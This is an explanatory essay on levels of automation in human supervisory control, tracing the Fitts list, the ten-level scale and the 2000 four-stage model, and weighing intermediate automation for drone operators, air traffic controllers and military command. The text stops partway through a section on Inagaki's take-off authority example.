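# Levels of automation and the case for intermediate levels in supervisory control

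## Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

Levels of automation describe how a person and a machine divide a job between them. At the bottom of the scale the person does everything by hand, at the top the machine chooses and acts alone, and most real systems are in between. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and designers of cockpits, control rooms and drones use it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Many researchers have since drawn from it the recommendation that when a person supervises risky, fast-moving work and may have to take over, the machine should gather and analyse information freely but only suggest or share the decisions. Judging that recommendation requires some vocabulary, most of which is older than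 the model.

### One operator, several drones

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automated processes, monitors them and intervenes when needed. For example, one operator might supervise four drones searching a stretch of coast. Each drone's autopilot holds its heading, height and speed. The operator marks search areas on a map, watches the video and fuel levels, and steps in when a drone finds something or is heading into danger.

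The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with an office. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff work out the details and send back summaries. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer must also close a control loop by itself, reading its sensors, acting, and reading them again without waiting for a person. The simplest example they give is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the closing door.

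Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. For the drone operator, planning means deciding which stretch of coast to search first, and instructing means assigning the areas. The operator spends most of the shift monitoring, making small corrections every few moments. Interventions are rarer and usually lead to new instructions. What the operator learns is useful later, in planning the next search.

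Each drone needs a person only now and then, so one person can serve several, which is much of the appeal of this arrangement. But serving several can make the work high-tempo, meaning that decisions arrive quickly and compete for attention, though there is usually some time for each. An operator whose drone will reach a danger zone in one minute has time to think, provided no other drone needs an answer in that minute. Suppose each of the four drones needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds. Decisions then fill 80 of every 120 seconds. With six drones they fill all 120, and the operator has no time left to watch the displays. Real requests also bunch together, so a queue forms well before that point.

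### Person or machine

Engineers already had a method for deciding who should do what, and it gave each task wholly to one side. It goes back to a report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US Air Navigation Development Board. In Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, ten psychologists compared people with the machines of the day. People, they judged, were better at six things:

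- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning from particular cases to general rules
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at five:

- responding fast and applying force smoothly
- repeating routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- calculating and deducing
- doing many things at once

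Taken literally, the Fitts list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, draws on more than a decade of teaching engineers to explain why they find such lists attractive. Engineers are trained to remove variability from systems, and people are a large source of it, so a list of strengths looks like a rule for where to remove people.

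The rule is hard to apply to an actual task. Rerouting a drone around a threat is a single decision, but it requires both calculation, which is in the machine's column, and judgment about whether the mission is still worth the detour, which is in the person's. The list also doesn't help with tasks that either could do acceptably or that neither does well. The comparison goes out of date as machines improve, and Fitts hedged the 1951 list with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines might later do.

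Another obstacle was that methods for deciding whether a person or a machine performs a function better required data on human performance that designers did not have. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers who have questioned predictions based on levels of automation, cite a 1985 assessment by Harold Price that found a "general weakness of applicability" in such methods.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collect the objections, including a logical one from Nehemiah Jordan in 1963. Jordan argued that to compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's function in a machine's terms. Once the description is exact enough, somebody can build a machine to perform that function, so the method always ends by replacing the person with a machine. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt to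 make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list because it is simple, applies to many kinds of system, and describes fairly well what engineers have automated. But they defend it as a scientific theory, meant to explain past allocations rather than guide new ones, so it offers little help to someone designing a drone control station. The human factors profession was still arguing about allocation in 1997, when its annual meeting debated the motion that nobody can ever allocate functions between people and machines rationally. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done...* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises the debate, which had two speakers on each side.

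### The 1978 scale

Choosing between people and machines was especially difficult for undersea work. By the 1970s, human divers were close to the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do varied jobs on the seabed unaided. The remaining option was the teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. However, direct control was slow when the water was murky and the signals arrived late. It made sense to let a computer do some of the work, which raised the question of how much it should do.

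Sheridan and Verplank (1978) took up the question in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of it covers practical matters such as undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms and the performance of human operators. One such system, an experimental arm at the same laboratory, let its operator record a few positions, combine them into a short program that took a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, and run the program with one button. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

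The ten-level scale was one table in this review. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the table in the 1978 report was meant to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never intended as guidance for design. The table below paraphrases the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worded it in 2000, the version most people quote. The last column follows from the scale but is not part of it.

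| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its choice | The computer acts when the time is up |
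| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

For each level, the original table also showed whether the human or the computer obtains the options, selects one, approves it, starts the action and reports on it. The short version dropped those columns and kept only a line of description for each level. Cummings reads what remains as mainly a scale of authority, with much less about how the human and the computer might work together. Critics have strongly emphasized this limitation.

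### One decision at six levels

Suppose drone 3 is one minute from entering the range of a missile site that has just appeared on the map. The drone's operator is busy identifying a boat on drone 1's camera.

At level 2 the screen shows every route around the site that the fuel allows. The operator compares them, picks one and enters the command. At level 4 the screen shows one recommended route. The operator can use it or draw another, but still has to enter the command. Level 5 adds an "accept" button that sends the recommended route to the drone.

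At level 6 the same route appears with a "reject" button and a countdown of, say, 30 seconds. The drone turns when the countdown ends unless the operator presses the button. At level 7 the drone turns at once and a message reports the change. At level 10 the computer decides whether the drone turns or stays on course. Nobody at the desk can stop it, and the operator may learn of a turn only by seeing it on the map.

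At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time. Given the same proposal, the two levels produce the same result if the operator looks at it before the time is up, because the drone flies the proposed route only if the operator likes it. The levels differ only when the operator does nothing. The drone then continues into missile range at level 5 and turns onto the proposed route at level 6, regardless of how good that route is.

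Planning software is fast but sometimes proposes bad routes. Cummings calls it "notoriously brittle" because it can allow only for the factors that its designers identified and quantified beforehand. Bad weather or a moving enemy can spoil a route that the software rated as ideal. Suppose one proposed route in ten is bad and the others do no harm. When the operator is too busy to answer, level 6 then does less harm on average than level 5, unless a bad route is more than ten times as harmful as flying into missile range. For a detour, that probably favours level 6. For the release of a weapon, level 5 is probably better, since waiting often does little harm and a mistake can be irreversible.

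The countdown also has to be long enough for the operator to decide whether to veto. If the operator needs 20 seconds to check a route and the countdown lasts 10, the system is in effect at level 7.

### What automation does to the supervisor

Five terms describe the state of the person in such a system. *Workload* is the demand a job places on a person's limited attention and effort; the 80 busy seconds in every 120 were a crude measure of it. *Situation awareness* is knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings, what it means and what will happen next. The drone operator has situation awareness if they know where the missile site is, see that drone 3's path crosses the site's range, and expect the drone to enter that range in a minute.

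*Complacency* is checking reliable automation too little to notice when it fails. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. An operator shows this bias by accepting a route because the screen shows it, or by assuming there is no threat because no alarm has sounded.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty people have in detecting a failure and taking over after a period of passive monitoring. The 1951 report had already described it. Fitts and his coauthors argued that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before. They thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. In supervisory control, people mostly monitor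 machines. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) noted that researchers had begun to discuss intermediate levels of automation as a remedy. They reasoned that an operator who stays involved in the work will keep better track of the situation and have less trouble taking over.

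## The 2000 model of four types of automation

The ten-level scale covers who chooses an action and who carries it out, but not the automation that comes before the choice. In the drone example, a sensor had already detected the missile site, and software had worked out that drone 3 was about to enter the site's range. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes these steps by dividing automation into four functions, each with its own level.

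### Four stages

The four functions follow a simplified account in which a person takes in information, works out what it means, decides, and acts. A machine can take over part or all of each step. Most of the examples in the table are the authors' own.

| Stage | What it involves | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and registering data | A radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern | Software filters the data and shows the operator only part of it |
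| Information analysis | Drawing inferences from the data | A display extends an aircraft's path a few minutes ahead | Software combines many variables into one picture, or a summary suited to the moment |
| Decision selection | Choosing among options | The computer lists the options (level 2) | The computer chooses, acts and then informs the person (level 7) |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | A person sorts the pages from a photocopier by hand | The photocopier sorts, collates and staples them |

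Acquisition and analysis together make up information automation. The line between analysis and decision matters most for the paper's later recommendations. In the 2000 model, it depends on whether the software has to put a value on outcomes. A display that predicts two aircraft will pass two miles apart is making a forecast, which will turn out right or wrong. Software that recommends turning one of them also relies on an assumption about how bad a delay is compared with a small risk of collision, even if no programmer ever wrote that assumption down.

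Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish highlighting from filtering within the acquisition stage. Highlighting marks an aircraft with a possible problem and leaves the others on the screen, while filtering removes some of them. If the software highlights the wrong aircraft, the controller can still see the right one, but a controller has no way to notice an aircraft that a filter has wrongly removed. High automation at this stage must therefore be more reliable than moderate automation.

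Action automation carries out the chosen action, replacing the operator's hand or voice. For example, when an aircraft leaves one air traffic controller's sector, that controller hands it off to the next. The controller still decides when to do so, but can complete the transfer with a single key press.

A system can have a different level of automation at each stage, so describing it takes four levels rather than one. The 2000 paper describes one system with fairly high automation of acquisition and little at the other stages, and another with high automation throughout. A drone control station could have excellent sensors and prediction software and still leave the operator to choose every route. Another station could recommend routes at level 4 while showing the operator almost none of the reasons for them. The second station ranks higher on the 1978 scale, although its operator may well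 be less able to judge the route.

The model grew out of *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report written at the request of the US Federal Aviation Administration by a panel that Wickens chaired. The panel used three scales, and the middle one, for decisions, was the familiar ten-level scale. The scale for action had only two positions, manual and automated.

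The panel's scale for information counted features. It asked whether a system could do six things:

- filter information
- send each user what is relevant to that user
- transform raw data into something more useful, such as the time until two aircraft meet
- state how confident it is
- compare sensors with one another to check them
- understand requests that users phrase freely

A system with all six features had a high level of information automation, one with some of them had an intermediate level, and one with none had a low level. Two years later, the three authors split information automation into acquisition and analysis, and replaced the two positions for action with a range.

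### Choosing a level

The panel had recommended that designers not automate something merely because the technology exists. The 2000 paper offers a procedure to put in place of that habit:

1. Choose which of the four functions to automate.
2. Pick a trial level for each.
3. Work out what that level would do to the people using the system: their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. These are the primary criteria.
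4. Consider how reliable the automation would be and what a wrong decision or action would cost. These are the main secondary criteria, alongside matters such as operating costs and legal liability.
5. Adjust the level and go through the criteria again.

Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical system in which level 4 improves both human and system performance compared with manual work, but any level above 6 makes performance worse. The primary criteria therefore set a lower bound of 4 and an upper bound of 6, and the designer uses the secondary criteria to choose a level within that range. Because the range includes recommendation alone, management by consent and management by exception, the designer must still decide whether the machine acts when the operator does nothing.

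Automation usually reduces **workload**. It can save the operator a search by providing a priority list, or a calculation by providing a predictor display. The National Research Council panel described a simulation of airspace near Amsterdam in which the researcher Hilburn gave experienced controllers either a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft or one that also suggested a solution. Both tools lowered the controllers' workload compared with working unaided. But automation can add work if it is hard to set up or needs a lot of typing, especially when the operator is already busy.

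Information automation can improve **situation awareness** by putting scattered data into one picture, but decision automation tends to reduce it because people are less aware of changes that somebody or something else makes. An operator who watches software choose one route after another has little reason to keep weighing the information behind each choice. The panel thought displaying what the automation was doing would not be enough to fix this, since people seem to remember the state of a system better when they make active choices about it.

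This doesn't split neatly by stage, however. One of the panel's own examples concerned flight strips, the slips on which controllers keep the history and planned route of each flight. Research by Isaac in 1997 linked automatic updating of the strips to a loss of situation awareness when the radar failed. Automatic updating is information automation, but it replaced a task that controllers had done themselves and that may have helped them remember the traffic.

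**Complacency** grows as automation becomes more reliable, because operators have less reason to check it and are more likely to miss a rare failure. The effect is strongest when the operator has other tasks, as someone supervising several drones normally does. It also occurs with information automation. The National Research Council panel cited a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without any obvious sign. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not check other sources of position information that would have revealed the error.

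Skills decay when people stop using them, and the panel had little doubt that this would happen with almost any function. Whether it matters depends on the skill. Controllers had become worse at entering data by hand, with no harm to safety. Losing the ability to resolve a conflict between two aircraft would be much more serious if the software that normally suggested solutions stopped working. The 2000 paper also cites a simulation by Kaber, Onal and Endsley in which people controlling a robot arm coped better with a malfunction after intermediate automation than after higher levels.

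### Reliability and the cost of errors

Automation has these benefits only if it is reliable, and reliability is hard to measure in advance. Parasuraman and colleagues warn against taking a reliability figure such as 0.997 at face value, because it is an estimate of an average and the uncertainty around it can be large. The National Research Council panel added that no analyst would have listed some failures, such as the power cut at New York's approach control centre caused by a construction worker with a backhoe.

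Software can also fail while doing what its designers intended. An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in June 1994 during a flight with a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had calculated a smooth levelling-off from the conditions when it entered that mode, with both engines delivering full power. It kept following that plan after one engine stopped delivering full power, so the nose pitched up steeply, the aircraft lost speed and the crew lost control. Component failure rates do not capture errors like this, in which no component breaks but the designers' assumptions no longer hold.

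Warnings have a reliability problem of their own, which the panel illustrated with some figures. Imagine an alarm that detects 999 of every 1,000 hazards and goes off wrongly on 5.9% of the occasions when there is no hazard. Suppose that a real hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000. Over a million occasions there are 1,000 hazards, and the alarm catches 999 of them. There are also 999,000 occasions without a hazard, and the alarm goes off on about 58,900 of those. Only about one alarm in 60 is then genuine:

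$$\frac{999}{999 + 58{,}941} \approx 0.017$$

An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is behaving reasonably, but will eventually ignore a real one. When airlines introduced ground-proximity and collision warnings, early versions gave so many false alarms that pilots tended to trust them less than they should have. For a designer following the procedure, this means that even an excellent detector may not justify a high level of information automation if what it detects is very rare.

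The other secondary criterion is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. When the risk is low, it matters little if the operator has lost track of the situation, and high automation of the decision is a good idea. It can even be necessary, because an operator who had to approve every trivial choice would have no attention left for the important ones.

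The National Research Council panel gave an example of each kind. If software hands an aircraft to the next controller, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is low. If software sends an instruction to the aircraft itself, the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one automatic handoff in 100 goes wrong and takes a telephone call to fix, while one automatic instruction in 10,000 goes wrong. The instruction is still riskier if its errors are, on average, more than 100 times as harmful as having to make that call, and they are, because one possible error is a collision.

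### The recommendation for air traffic control

The main worked example in the 2000 paper is future air traffic control. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend high automation of information acquisition and analysis, provided the designer can show that it is reliable. They recommend high automation of decisions only where the risk is low. For all other decisions, the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred option to the controller. If a designer still chooses fairly high decision automation for a risky situation, Parasuraman and colleagues want the controller to keep some part in carrying out the action.

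This closely follows the National Research Council panel's 1998 advice that automation of uncertain or risky decisions "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative". The panel allowed higher levels if designers prevented loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and made sure that controllers could recover from a failure.

These are upper bounds, and the authors say explicitly that a system need not reach them. A designer who stops at a list of options, or who leaves a decision entirely to the controller, is still within the recommendation. People who cite the model in favour of intermediate levels sometimes overlook this. The air traffic example gives a reason not to go above level 4 in risky decisions, but no reason to go up to level 4 from level 2.

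Strictly, the limit also excludes management by consent, which is level 5, but in practice levels 4 and 5 can differ only slightly. The National Research Council panel allowed for a controller working at levels 2 to 4 to send a suggested instruction to an aircraft with a single computer input, which is hard to distinguish from pressing "accept" at level 5. This problem arises because the upper half of the ten-level scale describes acting as well as deciding. The panel recognised this and applied its separate action scale only to the lower levels of decision automation.

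The panel was especially strict about air traffic control partly because controllers might have too little time to respond when automation fails. Airlines and regulators want automation because it lets more aircraft use the same airspace. If aircraft fly closer together, controllers have less time to keep them apart after a failure, and controllers who have lost some skill and awareness of the traffic need longer to respond. As an invented example, suppose a failure today leaves 90 seconds to act and a controller needs 60. If denser traffic cuts the available time to 60 seconds and lack of practice raises the time needed to 75, the controller can no longer respond in time. The panel had no measured times. It described its response-time curve as plausible but hypothetical, and asked for experiments on how quickly people respond to unexpected emergencies.

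Shortage of time can also justify more automation. Parasuraman and colleagues compare two systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The ground-proximity warning in an airliner is at level 4, since it recommends one manoeuvre, pulling up, and the pilot is free to ignore it. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is at level 7, since it takes control if the pilot does not react. At that time it was a proposal for combat aircraft, and it has since entered service.

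Both systems respond to the same danger and call for the same manoeuvre, but they differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing. A fighter pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, or may have too little time left to respond to a warning. The authors accept high decision automation when a person cannot act in time, even when the stakes are very high, and give the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as another example. High risk therefore justifies leaving a decision with the operator only if the operator has time to make it and some prospect of making it better than the automation would.

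### A last step by hand

An obvious weakness of level 4 is automation bias, especially when the operator is busy. Parasuraman and colleagues propose to counter this by keeping the last stage manual. A person who has to type or speak an instruction gets another chance to notice that it is wrong. This approach, which they call error trapping, gives up some automation of action to make automation of decisions safer.

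The National Research Council panel had given the same advice, and thought a manual or spoken last step was most useful when the computer suggests a single option. It applied the idea to data links, which send instructions from the ground to an aircraft as digital messages. A message that affects the control of the aircraft should load into the flight computer only when the pilot chooses to load it.

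How much the pilot should have to do is less clear. The right to refuse an instruction is a weak safeguard if the pilot can't see what is wrong with it. The 2000 paper relies on a flight simulation in which fewer pilots noticed an unsuitable instruction when they loaded it with one key press than when they entered it by hand. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, likewise found that pilots were often unable to detect conflicts and so failed to make informed decisions.

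However, entering instructions by hand takes time and keeps the pilot's eyes on the keyboard. An older study suggests that this can undo the benefit of manual entry. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), nine airline pilots flew simulated descents while a controller sent them instructions, some of them deliberately bad. Some of the bad instructions led into a thunderstorm, and others contained routing errors, such as directing the aircraft to a point that belonged to a different approach. In some runs the flight computer loaded the new route automatically, and in others the pilot had to program it.

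The pilots caught 96% of the 83 instructions that led into bad weather, so the loading procedure could make little difference there. They caught fewer of the 52 routing errors (excluding some ambiguous cases), 64% with automatic loading and 42% with manual programming. Error trapping predicts the opposite. Hahn and Hansman suggest that programming the computer took attention that the pilots could otherwise have spent checking whether the route made sense.

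The result is weak evidence against error trapping because there were too few errors for the difference to be statistically significant. The simulator's keyboard unit also differed from the one the pilots used at work, which may have made manual programming harder than usual. The result still shows why a manual step might fail to trap errors. Typing a string of waypoints makes a pilot check the spelling of each one, but a correctly spelled route can still lead to the wrong place.

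In the same experiment, the way the instruction reached the pilot had a stronger effect. When the new route appeared as a line on the map display, which also showed the weather radar, pilots immediately caught every instruction that led into a storm. When they read the instruction as text or heard it by radio, they immediately caught just over half, a statistically significant difference. Drawing the route over the weather is information automation, and it did more to expose bad decisions than typing did. This supports the authors' general preference for automating information, although the loading results cast some doubt on their particular remedy.

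Pilots normally read an instruction back to the controller, which may help them catch errors with less effort than typing it in. In runs with automatic loading, they seemed to catch more routing errors when they read the instruction back, but Hahn and Hansman had too little data to confirm this. If the effect is real, reading back would give the pilot a moment to consider the whole instruction.

### Gaps that the authors acknowledged

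Parasuraman and colleagues give no weights for their criteria, so their procedure can't be used as a formula, and they did not present it as one. Suppose that moving from level 4 to level 6 cuts an operator's workload by a third but doubles the time the operator needs to notice a failure. The designer must consider both effects under the procedure, but has no rule for weighing one against the other. Two competent designers could follow all five steps with the same data and choose different levels.

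The ten levels describe decisions. For information acquisition and analysis, the paper has no fixed scale, only examples of lower and higher automation, so "high information automation" is a vague recommendation. It could mean a display that highlights a threatened drone or one that hides the other three, and the authors explain why hiding them is more dangerous.

They also call their four-stage picture of the mind a gross simplification, but defend it as useful for design, whatever its merits as psychology. In real work the stages overlap, and people often act to find something out. A drone operator who turns a camera towards a blurred shape is acting, acquiring information and testing a guess at the same time. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the scheme in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts David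 Kaber had raised about its value in design.

The recommendation places stricter limits on decision automation than on information automation, which makes sense if errors in decision automation do more damage. The most consequential gap was the lack of evidence on this point. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens knew of only one experiment, by Crocoll and Coury, that had directly compared the effects of errors in the two.

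## The argument for intermediate levels in fast-paced work

The 2000 paper set upper limits on decision automation but gave no reason to approach them. The argument for intermediate levels adds a lower limit. A supervisor of fast-paced work needs some help with decisions, but not so much that they can no longer take over. The argument has four premises:

1. Making every decision by hand overloads the supervisor.
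2. High automation of decisions removes the knowledge that the supervisor needs to take over.
3. The automation will sometimes be wrong.
4. When it is wrong, the supervisor has to rescue the situation.

The conclusion is that the person and the machine should share the decisions. The case against high automation depends on all of the last three premises. Lost knowledge does no harm if the automation never fails, and keeping a supervisor informed is pointless if nobody expects the supervisor to act.

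### Overload and lost knowledge

There is good evidence that supervisors become overloaded, but manual control is only one cause. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* describes a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles. The operators gave only high-level instructions and flew nothing by hand, yet performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, whether the work came slowly or quickly. Supervising fewer vehicles is therefore a remedy for overload, as is raising the level of automation.

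Sharing decisions may also save less work than automating them. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reports a computer simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared levels 5, 6 and 7 during an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor. Of the three, only level 5 requires the operator's approval. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best results for mental workload. The operators were also simulated, so the results depend on the model's assumptions about how people work.

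*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) offers an explanation for the second premise. When software rates the options, the operator doesn't have to, and may not see the data the ratings are based on. The operator may also stop looking for options that the software did not offer. For example, a drone operator who approves a recommended route may know only that the software rated it highest, whereas one who picked the route from a threat map would know why it passes north of the missile site.

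Other kinds of automation can also leave people unaware of what is happening. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) covers 37 failures, including the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 airliner near Chicago. Ice had built up on the wings, and the crew did not know that the autopilot was countering the aircraft's tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected, and the aircraft rolled so sharply that the surprised crew could not recover. This was action automation, because the autopilot was carrying out a course that people had chosen.

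Information automation had a similar effect in an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman that Sheridan and Nadler also describe. Air traffic controllers used a highly reliable tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. In one scenario, the tool missed a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. The controllers noticed the conflict very late or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than controllers did in the same scenario without the tool. The second premise therefore applies to automated information as well as automated decisions, which weakens the case for automating information without limit.

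The argument also assumes, without saying so, that sharing a decision both saves effort and preserves the operator's knowledge, but these aims conflict. Suppose that choosing a route takes 12 seconds, reviewing a recommended one takes 8, and pressing "accept" takes 1. Management by consent then saves the operator 4 seconds per decision with a proper review and 11 seconds without one. Seven of those 11 seconds come from skipping the review that would have kept the operator informed, and operators have the most reason to skip it when they are busy.

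### Errors and rescues

The effect of automation errors depends on how common they are. People rely less on a diagnostic aid as it becomes less reliable, but according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, they may keep using one that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Highly reliable automation has the opposite problem, complacency. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, and Rovira and colleagues found it in a battlefield simulation. The paradox concerns the harm from each error, but total harm can still fall if errors become rarer. Suppose one aid is right 80% of the time and its operator catches 60% of its errors. Out of 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong and the operator misses 8 of them. If a better aid is right 99% of the time and its operator catches only 10% of its errors, the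 operator misses fewer than one error per 100 recommendations. The less reliable aid is preferable only if each error missed with the better aid is at least about nine times as harmful.

The fourth premise describes a common way of designing systems. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them, and discussed the "classic" approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. As Sheridan and Nadler summarise one of the ironies, a designer who wants to eliminate the operator still relies on that person for the tasks the designer cannot automate, which may well be the hardest ones.

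An operator who is responsible for recovering from an emergency may still be unable to do it. Sheridan and Nadler note that switching automation off in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow, and that leaving it on has also led to disaster because the automation could not handle the situation. They conclude that no single level guarantees safety, and recommend moving back towards manual control in abnormal situations that higher levels cannot handle. To follow that advice, an operator has to recognise in time that the situation is abnormal.

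### The recommendation for military command

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the 2000 model to the US Army's Future Combat Systems, in which soldiers would supervise robotic air and ground vehicles, in the extreme case while moving and under fire. They recommend automating information acquisition and analysis to a very high level if necessary, but keeping decision automation at a moderate level unless designers can assure very high reliability, which Parasuraman and his colleagues say is rarely possible.

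Their abstract sets a stricter requirement of 100% reliability. No software for battlefield decisions is likely to be perfect, so under this wording the exception would never apply. Under the looser wording, a designer with good test results could argue for high automation, but the authors give no figure for how reliable the software must be. Any such figure would also have to depend on how much harm an error would do.

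For decisions that involve lethal force or safety, they define a moderate level as one at which the operator takes part in the steps leading to the decision and also makes the final choice. This demands more than management by consent, because someone who only presses "accept" makes the final choice without taking part in the earlier steps. They want people to be able to override lethal systems because the commander's goals may change, friendly forces may be in danger, and events may occur that the automation cannot handle.

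One of the 2007 paper's examples fits this recommendation poorly. The Theater High Altitude Area Defense system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has relatively high automation of information and decision selection. Only action implementation has low automation, so a person controls whether the system carries out its choice. This is closer to the 2000 paper's fallback of keeping a person involved in the action. The 2007 paper also allows specific safety responses, such as measures to protect a vehicle's crew, to start without the crew's permission.

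### Many decisions and very fast decisions

The 2000 paper allows high decision automation in three cases: when the risk is low, when there is no time for a human to respond, and when nobody expects a person to intervene if the automation fails. A driverless airport shuttle with no attendant might fit the third case if it can stop safely after a fault. A drone over the sea has no comparable way to stop, so a designer cannot make the third case apply just by removing the operator from the plan.

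Low risk is the easiest of the three conditions to apply. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues are developing a digital assistant for air traffic controllers and confine its adaptive automation to non-critical support tasks. Controllers can then hand over some work and still make the decisions that keep aircraft apart.

The condition about time is easier to misapply because "fast-paced" can describe two problems. In high-tempo work, a person has time for each decision but not for all of them, as when a drone operator controls too many vehicles. The other problem is having very little time for even one decision. A pilot whose engine fails during take-off, for example, may have only one or two seconds. A second operator or fewer vehicles would help the drone operator but not the pilot. The argument for sharing decisions applies only to the first problem because it assumes that a person has time to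 contribute.

A long queue can leave the operator too little time to decide. If a decision has a 30-second deadline and waits 25 seconds for the operator's attention, the operator has only 5 seconds to make it. Management by exception can also leave too little time. Cummings and colleagues report that operators of the Patriot air defence system have about 15 seconds to reject a decision to fire when it is in automatic mode. The researchers consider this too short to deal with false targets on the radar or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

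Letting the operator call for more help may not solve the problem either. Inagaki quotes William Rouse's argument that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that in some cases the aid itself would have to change how much help it gives.

### Comparing the errors of person and machine

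A designer can make part of this choice by calculation. The 2000 paper defined risk as the probability of an error times its cost, and in the same year two of its authors applied similar reasoning to detecting failures. The method that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose takes these inputs:

- how often the person and the machine each miss a failure
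- how often each raises a false alarm
- how common failures are
- the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions

The following formula is a simplified illustration that counts only the costs of errors. Let $p$ be the probability of a failure on a given occasion, $m$ the probability of missing one, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the expected cost per occasion is:

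$$p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

The designer calculates this cost with the person's error rates and then with the machine's, and assigns the task to whichever has the lower cost. Suppose a drone's engine has a fault on one check in 1,000. A person misses 20% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. The machine misses 1% of the faults but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other checks. With these invented figures, the machine is better if a missed fault costs more than about 100 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio, the person is better.

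The result depends on the accuracy of the error rates. A person's miss rate when working alone can be a poor guide to their miss rate when supervising a machine, as the experiment with the conflict tool showed. Sheridan and Parasuraman say that the method can also compare different modes of automation, but the designer would need to measure people's errors separately in each mode, since the mode may change how closely they look.

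### When authority should pass to the machine

Inagaki used expected losses to decide who should have authority at each moment, using the example of an engine failure during take-off. The critical speed, V1, depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue, climb and then make an emergency landing.

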